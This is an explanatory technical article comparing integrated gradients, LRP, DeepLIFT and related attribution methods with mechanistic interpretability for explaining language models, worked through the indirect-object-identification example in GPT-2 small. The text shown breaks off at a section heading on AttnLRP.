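# Integrated Gradients and Other Attribution Methods Compared with Mechanistic Interpretability for Explaining Language Models

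## What the two kinds of explanation try to show

Attribution methods and mechanistic interpretability are two families of techniques for explaining why a neural network produces a particular output. An attribution method scores each part of the input, such as each word of a prompt, by how much it contributed to the output. Integrated gradients (IG), introduced in 2017, is one of the best known. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens between input and output. Researchers change a model's internal state while it runs and measure how the output changes. From many such experiments, they work out which parts of the network produce a behaviour and what information those parts pass to one another.

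The two kinds of explanation began separately but now overlap. Researchers also apply attribution methods, including IG, to the internal parts of a language model instead of the words of the prompt, and these are some of the fastest ways to find which parts are important. A fair comparison therefore has to consider both what each method scores and how it calculates the score.

### The parts of a transformer

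Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Each layer uses the stream to compute two additions to it, first with attention heads and then with an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). At each position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Attention heads are the only parts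 that move information from one token to another. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of individual neurons, though "activation" can also mean any value the model computes along the way.

If $x_0$ is the embedding at the last position, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention heads and the MLP layer add there in layer $l$, the stream after $L$ layers is

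$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

A final matrix turns $x_L$ into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, each logit is also a sum of direct contributions from single heads and MLP layers, ignoring a normalisation step that rescales the vector. This makes it reasonable to ask about single components. But the sum counts only what a component adds directly to the output. A head in layer 3 may directly add almost nothing to the logits and still matter a great deal, because a head in layer 9 uses its output. A connection through which one component's output enters a later component's input is called an edge.

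### One prompt and two accounts of it

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store ..." is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studies it in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A simple rule that solves the task is to predict whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause.

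Any explanation of the prediction needs a single number to explain, called the target score. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this type, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, and most of the remaining probability went to words that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those other words, and it doesn't change when a component raises the logits of both names equally.

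A token attribution for this prompt gives every token a score. The tokens of interest are "Mary" and the two occurrences of "John". The first "John" only supplies a second candidate, while the second determines the right answer, which would become "John" if "Mary" replaced it. High scores on the names and low ones on "store" and "milk" would suggest that the model relied on the words a reader would expect, but they would not show how the second mention of John leads the model to prefer "Mary".

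A mechanistic account identifies parts of the network and describes what information passes between them. In Wang and colleagues' account, which involves 26 attention heads, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice and pass this information to later heads, which copy the other name to the end of the prompt. A circuit is a set of components and edges proposed as the source of a behaviour.

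Both kinds of explanation rely on a comparison, because a contribution is always measured against a reference. This reference, the baseline, is an input or activation that stands for "absent", often a vector of zeros. Mechanistic work more often uses a counterfactual input, a matched prompt with one change that alters the expected output, such as "Mary gave" for "John gave". Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar and remove the right answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the behaviour under study is choosing the indirect object over a random name, which differs from producing the indirect object at all. Two researchers who use the same model, prompt and method but different counterfactuals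 can therefore find different components without either making a mistake.

### What to score and how to compute it

Researchers can score tokens, components or edges. Components range from whole MLP layers and heads down to single neurons and learned features. Learned features are directions in activation space, found by an auxiliary network, that researchers hope each stand for one concept. Any of these can be scored in several ways.

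The direct way to measure the effect of a token or component is to change it, rerun the model, and record how the target score changes. For a token, this means deleting or replacing it. For a component, it usually means activation patching, where the model runs on the IOI prompt but one head's output is replaced with its output on the counterfactual input. This gives the exact effect of that one change, but it takes a separate run for each item, which is impractical for the many edges in a large model.

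Gradients take much less computation, because one backward pass through the network yields them for every token and component at once. The gradient of the target score with respect to a vector lists how fast the score changes as each number in the vector changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the actual value and the baseline gives an estimate of how a full replacement would change the score. The estimate is exact where the score responds linearly. It is wrong where the response flattens out, because the gradient there is close to zero even if the input mattered a lot. IG reduces this error by averaging gradients at points along a straight path from baseline to input.

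A propagation rule passes the target score backwards from the output, layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each operation so that the total stays the same. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the standard example, and RelP is a later adaptation of LRP to the model's internal parts.

These choices are independent of one another, as the table shows. IG has an entry in all three columns.

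| Way of computing the score | Tokens | Components | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | Gradient × input | Attribution patching | Edge attribution patching (EAP) |
| Integrated gradients | IG on token embeddings | IG on activations | EAP-IG |
| Propagation rule | LRP | RelP on neurons | RelP on edges |
| Intervention | Deleting or replacing a token | Activation patching | Patching one edge at a time |

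Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide an example from the middle column. They looked for the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and "The parent" to "is". For each neuron, the IG path ran from its activation on the counterfactual input to its activation on the original one. Without matched prompts, they started the path at zero. They then scored the same neurons with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten their IG needed. A claim that mechanistic interpretability beats integrated gradients, or the reverse, is too vague to test until someone specifies the column.

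### Whether the difference is one of kind

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate research communities have been solving the same problem under different names. Each takes a model output and uses a function to assign scores to a set of items, which may be input features, internal components or, in a third field called data attribution, training examples. All three fields use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. For example, covering part of an image, retraining without one example and corrupting one activation are the same perturbation experiment applied to different items. All three also have methods based on Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The paper suggests using gaps in its table of methods to find new ones to try,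 such as second derivatives for components.

They concede that their three techniques don't cover some methods, including sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that find learned features. This exception is larger than it may look, because deciding which units to score is a large part of mechanistic work, and an attribution function takes the list of units as given.

The opposing view is older than the argument for unity. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. These gradient heat maps over image pixels dominated the field at the time but faced growing scepticism. The paper identifies four current meanings of the term. The strictest covers only research that uncovers causal mechanisms at the level of a model's intermediate representations, and the loosest covers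 all interpretability research.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stay close to the strict meaning of "mechanistic". They require an analysis to engage with the model's internals and to establish cause and effect by intervening. Token attribution, the left-hand column of the table, fails this test because it identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. The methods in the bottom cells of the other two columns clearly pass. Those in the cells above are harder to classify, especially EAP-IG, which scores internal connections but estimates the effect of an intervention without performing one. Barez and colleagues accept that attribution on internal representations begins to overlap with mechanistic methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already noted that mechanistic researchers were using gradient attribution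 again, four years after Olah chose the term "mechanistic" to exclude it.

Papers disagree about whether gradient scores are causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy, classes all gradient-based scores as associations relative to a chosen reference, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) holds that IG can compute causal effects. The disagreement is partly over whether "causal" refers to a feature's effect on an outcome in the world or an embedding's effect on the network's output. The first depends on the process that produced the data, while researchers can measure the second directly by changing the embedding. IG scores add up to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline, a property known as completeness. Their sum therefore equals the effect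 of replacing the whole input, but one token's score need not equal the effect of replacing that token alone.

An intervention doesn't settle everything either. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten mechanistic papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its measurements to support its causal claims. A second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, found a similar pattern, although the exact counts varied with the coding rules. The samples are small, but the IOI case illustrates the problem. If patching a head lowers the logit difference, the head matters on those prompts, but showing that its function is to detect repeated names requires further experiments. Zhang and colleagues are right that the methods share the same arithmetic, but that arithmetic can support a strong or a weak claim about what a component does.

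### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two and show why with an invented system. Its heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who see the heat maps make better decisions because the sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, even though every heat map misrepresents what the model relied on.

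They argue that human judgement therefore cannot test faithfulness. Anyone who knows English would approve of a heat map that picks out "Mary" and the second "John", but they would be relying on their own knowledge of grammar. A circuit diagram in which every head has a sensible name can be just as persuasive. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, adds that all existing tests of faithfulness are proxies with their own assumptions, and that their results can differ between tasks and models.

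For token scores the common proxy is erasure: remove the tokens with the highest scores and check that the prediction changes, or remove the lowest and check that it does not. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat-map explanations assume the contributions of different tokens are independent, which they do not endorse. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, Mueller and colleagues use the ratio

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

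where $m$ is the target score. To get $m(C)$ one ablates everything outside the circuit, which means overwriting those activations with values from counterfactual inputs or with averages; $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated one 0, and the circuit 2.8. The circuit's faithfulness by this test is then 0.8.

An erasure test has no equivalent of that 0.8. Erasure changes the text and runs the whole network on it to check a claim about which words matter, typically for one prompt at a time, whereas ablation keeps the text and disables most of the network to check whether the remaining parts suffice, usually on average over many prompts. The ablation result also depends on what information the disabled parts still carry. Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages over three-name prompts, which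 preserve the information that a name comes last. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the remaining parts suffice for choosing between "Mary" and "John", and wouldn't explain how the model comes to expect a name there.

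## How integrated gradients scores the tokens of a prompt

Saturation is the flattening of a network's output that makes a single gradient misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, illustrate it with a tiny network. It has one input and one ReLU, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

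$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and only $x$ could have caused this. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, because a small change there has no effect, so gradient × input gives $x$ a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

IG averages the gradient over every point on the path from the baseline to the input. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance from baseline to input gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is how much the output rose.

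### The formula and why the scores add up

Let $F$ be the target score as a function of many inputs, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ the baseline. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line between them lies the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The IG score of input number $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

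In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With five points in the ReLU example, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 points, it is 0.99. Each point requires one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

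Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the target score at each point of the path. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all inputs of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

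Two ordinary runs of the model, which give $F(x)$ and $F(x')$, are enough to check the calculation. If the scores do not add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the calculation needs more points.

The proof assumes that $F$ is continuous along the path and has a gradient almost everywhere on it. This assumption still holds if the path crosses the kink in a ReLU, but it fails if the path runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal along the whole path, the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on it, and the IG score is undefined.

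### Axioms, paths and the claim of uniqueness

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to settle the division with axioms because they did not trust experiments to do so. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels lowers a network's output, the scores may be good, or the network may simply never have seen an image with holes in it. Besides completeness, they asked for the following:

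- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. A companion axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that the function doesn't depend on.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however they are built.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
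- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the ReLU example shows. LRP fails implementation invariance because its rules depend on how the network splits the calculation into layers. IG satisfies implementation invariance because a function's gradient is the same however a network computes it. This also means that IG scores can't be used to distinguish two mechanisms with identical outputs.

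Other paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness but can divide the total very differently. For example, take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG gives $x_1$ the whole increase of 1, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the straight line. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, because the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to move. The opposite order gives it all to $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

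They nevertheless claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the companion to sensitivity. They also claimed that, among single-path methods, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry. The mathematics came from economics, where $F$ is the cost of a shared project and each $x_i$ is one participant's demand. In 1974, Aumann and Shapley proposed increasing all demands proportionally from zero and having each participant pay, for each unit of their demand, its average marginal cost along the way. This is IG with a baseline of zero. Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that, in this setting, the methods satisfying comparable axioms are exactly the averages of path methods.

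*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share, but a word can lower a target score, in which case its own score should be negative. Once negative scores are possible, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms, and Friedman's result does not cover them. The theorem can be repaired by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. The paper also cites an objection by Lerma and Lucas, who found other single-path methods that satisfy every axiom on the 2017 list, including symmetry.

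Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved several corrected versions of the uniqueness claim. In one of them, IG is the only method that follows a single path without doubling back, preserves symmetry, and gives the same scores when an input's units or zero point change. This result singles out IG only for someone who accepts these axioms.

These theorems don't specify which baseline to use. If the baseline in the ReLU example is 1.5 instead of 0, the score of $x = 2$ drops from 1 to 0, because the output is the same at both ends. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, presents a flat path like this one as a failure of IG. But the output in its own ReLU example is zero along the whole path, so there is no change to divide and zero is the correct score for that baseline. The example is better evidence of a poorly chosen baseline than of a flaw in IG.

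### From a prompt to one score per token

A prompt cannot contain 30% of a word, so IG for language models works on embeddings. The IOI prompt has 16 tokens, and GPT-2 small stores 768 numbers for each. The procedure has five steps:

1. Look up the embedding of every token in the prompt.
2. Choose a baseline vector for every position.
3. Create a series of intermediate inputs in which all 16 vectors have moved the same fraction of the way from baseline to embedding.
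4. Run the model on each intermediate input, compute the target score, and backpropagate from it to the 16 vectors.
5. Average the gradients over the series, multiply them by the differences between embedding and baseline, and add up the 768 results at each position.

The score of token $t$ is the dot product $(e_t - e'_t) \cdot \bar{g}_t$, where $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $e'_t$ is its baseline vector and $\bar{g}_t$ is the average gradient at that position. Summing over the dimensions preserves completeness and keeps the sign. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the prompt and 0.3 for the baseline. The 16 scores then add up to 3.2, and any token that favours "John" has a negative score.

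Some researchers take the length of each token's vector instead of adding up its dimensions. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a common alternative for plain gradients, and Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) do the same with IG in *Jacobian Scopes*. This makes every score positive, but the token scores no longer satisfy completeness. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) adds up the dimensions, then uses the absolute value of each token's score to measure how strongly whole segments of a model's reasoning influence its answer. Two heat maps labelled "integrated gradients" may therefore differ only because of how the token scores were calculated from the dimensions.

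### Choosing what to explain

An explanation of the logit of "Mary" alone has to cover everything that makes "Mary" a reasonable next word, including the grammar that makes a name or noun likely after "gave a bottle of milk to". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show that this can obscure more informative tokens. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Gradient × input for "barking" alone tends to give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which mainly signals that a verb ending in "-ing" comes next. To explain why the model predicted "barking" instead of a specific alternative, they compute the gradient of the difference between the two logits. "Dog" then stands out when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" when it is "walking".

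"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" tested plain gradients, gradient × input and erasure, not IG, but its approach of explaining why a model predicts one token rather than another also works with IG. Because IG is linear in the output being explained, a token's score for the logit difference is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The final "to" might therefore score high for each name alone but near zero for the difference.

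Yin and Neubig found that, on sentences designed to test grammar, contrastive scores for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo identified the word that determines the correct form more often than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. The gain tended to be larger when the relevant word was further from the prediction. The test measures agreement with English grammar, so the result is evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Contrastive targets would make sense even without this result, because someone who asks why the model chose "Mary" over "John" is asking about a difference.

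With a contrastive target, a researcher also doesn't have to choose between explaining logits and log-probabilities. That choice matters when explaining a single token. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, computed IG scores for a token's logit, probability and log-probability on 120 questions and compared how they ranked the prompt's tokens. The rank correlations were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings differ because the softmax function makes a token's probability depend on every other logit in the vocabulary, and the strength of that dependence varies along the path. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities exactly equals the difference between their logits, because the term that depends on the whole vocabulary is the same for both and cancels.

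### Choosing what counts as absent

The baseline changes the question as much as the target does. The table shows four combinations for the IOI prompt.

| Target score | Baseline | Tokens that can get a score | What the scores divide up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | Zero vectors | All 16 | Everything that raises or lowers "Mary", including grammar |
| "Mary" minus "John" | Zero vectors | All 16 | The preference for "Mary", compared with the preference after blank vectors |
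| "Mary" minus "John" | Same sentence with three unrelated names | The three names | The preference for "Mary", given a sentence of this form |
| "Mary" minus "John" | "Mary gave" instead of "John gave" | The second "John" | The effect of changing who gives the milk |

A token that is the same in the prompt and the baseline always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same effect in images, where black pixels score zero against a black baseline, even in a picture of a blackbird. In the last row of the table, the first "Mary" scores zero although the model could hardly have produced the answer without it. The second "John" then gets the whole change in the logit difference, because of completeness. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the original prompt and −3.5 for the counterfactual one, "John" scores 7. Running the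 model once on each prompt would give the same number without any gradients, so IG on tokens is only informative when the baseline changes several of them.

Counterfactual baselines require a matched prompt, which most text does not have. *Week 7*, a set of course notes from the interpretability group Bau Lab, lists zero vectors, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and advises students always to justify their choice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended zero vectors for text, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents the least important word possible. They conceded that a zero vector isn't a valid input to a text model. They also advised checking that the model's target score is close to zero at the baseline, so that the attributions explain the output itself and not its difference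 from an arbitrary value.

Another common choice is the padding token, which is added to short texts to make all texts in a batch the same length. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that the padding embedding is untrained and could lie very close to a meaningful word. He prefers the mask token of models such as BERT, which learn by filling in masked words and therefore have a trained representation of a missing word. GPT-2 has no such token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a diffusion language model, which writes text by gradually replacing masks with words. The paper argues that autoregressive models, which generate tokens one at a time from left to right, have no trained equivalent, and that neither zero vectors nor padding tokens represent absence for them. Most mechanistic studies use autoregressive models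 such as GPT-2 and Llama, for which any baseline other than ordinary text is a makeshift substitute for missing input.

### Points between embeddings

Even with a sensible baseline, the path passes through inputs unlike any the model received in training. For example, the vector halfway between the embedding of "Mary" and a zero vector is not the embedding of any token, but the gradient there counts as much as the gradient at the real prompt.

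Liu and colleagues measured the gradients between a zero baseline and the prompt in a Llama 3.2 model. About 1% of the way from the baseline, almost all the gradient was on the first few tokens, and it fell off roughly exponentially with position. They attribute this to attention sinks, where many attention heads place most of their weight on the first tokens regardless of what those tokens are. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The gradients near the baseline were large enough to dominate the average, and the final scores obscured "Columbia", the word the researchers considered decisive for the prediction "liberal". That judgement comes from human readers and concerns one prompt, but the large gradients near the baseline were measured, and they mean that IG gives a lot of weight to inputs the model will never receive.

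Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. From the input word, their algorithm searches the nearest words in embedding space for an anchor. It adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that does not lie between the input word and the baseline, because the coordinates must move steadily in one direction for the sum to approximate the integral. It uses the result as the next point and repeats the search from the anchor. The adjusted points are still not words, but they are closer to them. In one sentiment classifier, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.34 to 0.23. With a padding baseline, this method beat ordinary IG in erasure tests for eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

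When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, ordinary IG did better. In all nine combinations, masking the 20% of tokens that IG scored highest lowered the probability of the predicted class more than masking the 20% that the discretized method scored highest. Much of the apparent benefit of a better path may therefore have come from using a bad baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) combines a new non-linear path with a mask-token baseline.

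Enguehard's own method, sequential IG, moves one word at a time from the mask to its embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. This avoids inputs in which every word is partway between the mask and its embedding, and it did better than ordinary IG in most of his tests. Completeness no longer holds for the whole sentence, but the scores of each word's dimensions still add up to the target score for the full sentence minus the target score with that word masked. Apart from numerical error and a final rescaling, sequential IG therefore gives the same scores as masking each word in turn and recording the change, which takes one run per word and no gradients. Its good results in tests that mask words are therefore unsurprising, and they support erasure at least as much as they support IG. Both sequential IG and the discretized method were tried only on BERT-type classifiers of film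 reviews.

### When the model wrote part of the text

The IOI task has a fixed prompt and one next token to explain. When a model writes a longer answer, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no definite meaning until the researcher has specified five things, which he calls an attribution contract:

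- the score to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability;
- what stays fixed while the inputs move from baseline to actual value;
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole passage;
- the process that generates the text, such as left-to-right prediction or diffusion;
- which tokens or other features are eligible for a score.

His example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token is eligible, "Le chien est" gets most of the credit for "noir", since those words strongly influence what can come next. If "Le chien est" stays fixed and only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes to "black". In the formula, a fixed token's baseline is its own embedding, so the token still influences the model but scores zero. For the whole French sentence, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, again with only the prompt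 eligible.

Both answers are correct, but to different questions, and Nguyen calls confusing them the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and an IG map puts most of the weight on the words of the summary just before it. The map shows only that those words helped to predict the next one. A developer who concludes from it that the document had nothing to do with the error is committing the fallacy. To find out which part of the document contributed, the developer has to hold the summary fixed and score only the document.

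Nguyen measured how much this matters in OLMoE-1B-7B, using the model's answers of at most 16 tokens to 120 factual questions. When every token was eligible, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question received 25%, and the chat template's formatting tokens received 36%. Much of that 36% went to the marker at the very start, which acts as an attention sink. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and on average nearly half of the top five were different. These results come from short answers by one model with a zero baseline, so the percentages may not hold for long documents, but the ranking changed enough that a heat map is hard to interpret without a stated contract.

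Completeness can also depend on what stays fixed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. As the embeddings move along the path, the router's selection can switch abruptly, making the output jump. The gradient does not capture these jumps, and the proof of completeness assumes that there are none. In Nguyen's tests on 60 questions, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the true change was 56% of that change with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When he kept the router's original selection throughout, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. A diffusion model without this problem still had a gap of 18% with 256 points, well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues had reached on smaller networks.

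The scores were still useful when the gap was large. For 91% of OLMoE's predictions, removing tokens in order of their IG scores worked better than removing them in random order, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking performed.

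## Other ways of scoring input tokens

IG takes dozens or hundreds of backward passes to explain one prediction. Several other methods need only one, and attention-based scores need none because they reuse attention weights that the model already computes. At the other extreme, exact Shapley values require running the model on every possible subset of the tokens.

### Gradient × input and DeepLIFT

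Gradient × input takes one forward and one backward pass. It scores each token by the dot product of the token's gradient and embedding, which is the same as IG with a zero baseline and a single point on the path, the prompt itself. It suffers from saturation, and a deep network's gradient can also change erratically between nearby inputs, a problem Ferrando and colleagues list as gradient shattering.

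DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, deals with saturation but requires one extra forward pass. It runs the network on both the input and a baseline and records every neuron's activation. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input.

In the saturated network from earlier, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the number entering the ReLU from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's ratio of output change to input change is therefore 0.5, although the slope at the input is 0. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so $x$ scores 0.5 × 2 = 1, as it does with IG. DeepLIFT also satisfies completeness but, like LRP, lacks implementation invariance. Its original rules cover only linear steps and functions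 of a single number, whereas attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP costs about as much as gradient × input, but its backward pass divides up the target score instead of computing slopes. The share that arrives at a neuron or token is its relevance. The guiding principle is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer add up to the same total:

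$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(L)} = F(x).$$

Here $R_i^{(0)}$ is the relevance of input $i$ and $F(x)$ is the target score. The relevances sum to the target score itself, not to its change from a baseline, although several of the rules implicitly use zero as a reference.

For a linear step, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron, for a total of 4, and the neuron's relevance is 8. The inputs then get 8 × 6/4 = 12 and 8 × (−2)/4 = −4, which add up to 8. In general, if $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, the rule is

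$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The constant $b_j$ absorbs a share that never reaches a token, so conservation is only approximate in networks that have such constants. Without them, the rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. Most of the work in adapting LRP to transformers therefore lies in the nonlinear steps.

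**Normalisation.** Before each attention or MLP layer, a transformer rescales the vector to a standard size. Layer normalisation computes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \varepsilon}}.$$

Doubling the input $x$ to layer normalization leaves the output $y$ almost unchanged. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that gradient × input consequently loses nearly all the relevance at this step. Only a fraction $\varepsilon/(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \varepsilon)$ gets through, about one millionth for typical values. The paper's solution is to treat the denominator as a constant, which leaves two linear operations, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed number.

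The effect is easy to check with RMSNorm, the simpler version in Llama models, which divides by the root mean square $r$ without subtracting the mean. For $x = (1, 7)$, $r$ is 5 and the output is $(0.2, 1.4)$. Let the target score be the sum of the outputs, 1.6. Gradient × input gives the two inputs scores of 0.168 and −0.168, which add up to 0. With $r$ held at 5, the step is $y = x/5$, and the scores are 0.2 and 1.4, which add up to 1.6.

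**Attention.** A head's output at position $j$ is

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the transformed vector, or value, from position $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The prompt affects this sum through both the values and the weights. Ali and colleagues hold the weights constant, which leaves an ordinary weighted sum that is linear in the values. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the values are 5 and 10, the contributions are 4 and 2, and the head's relevance divides in that ratio. In practice, a programmer marks the attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, so that the backward pass skips them, and then runs gradient × input.

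**Gated MLPs.** Activation functions such as SiLU multiply a number by a factor that depends on that number, and holding the factor constant makes this step linear too. Many recent models also use gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, gradient × input gives each the full product, 6, for a total of 12. The half-rule gives each 3. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) include the half-rule in the set of rules for *RelP*, which applies LRP to internal components.

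When attention weights are held constant, a token gets no relevance for its effect on them. In the IOI prompt, the second "John" matters largely because it changes where later heads attend. Suppose one of those heads copies "Mary" to the end of the prompt. All the relevance that passes through that head goes back through the value vector at "Mary", and the second "John" gets none for changing the head's attention.

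### AttnLRP and the limits of propagation rules

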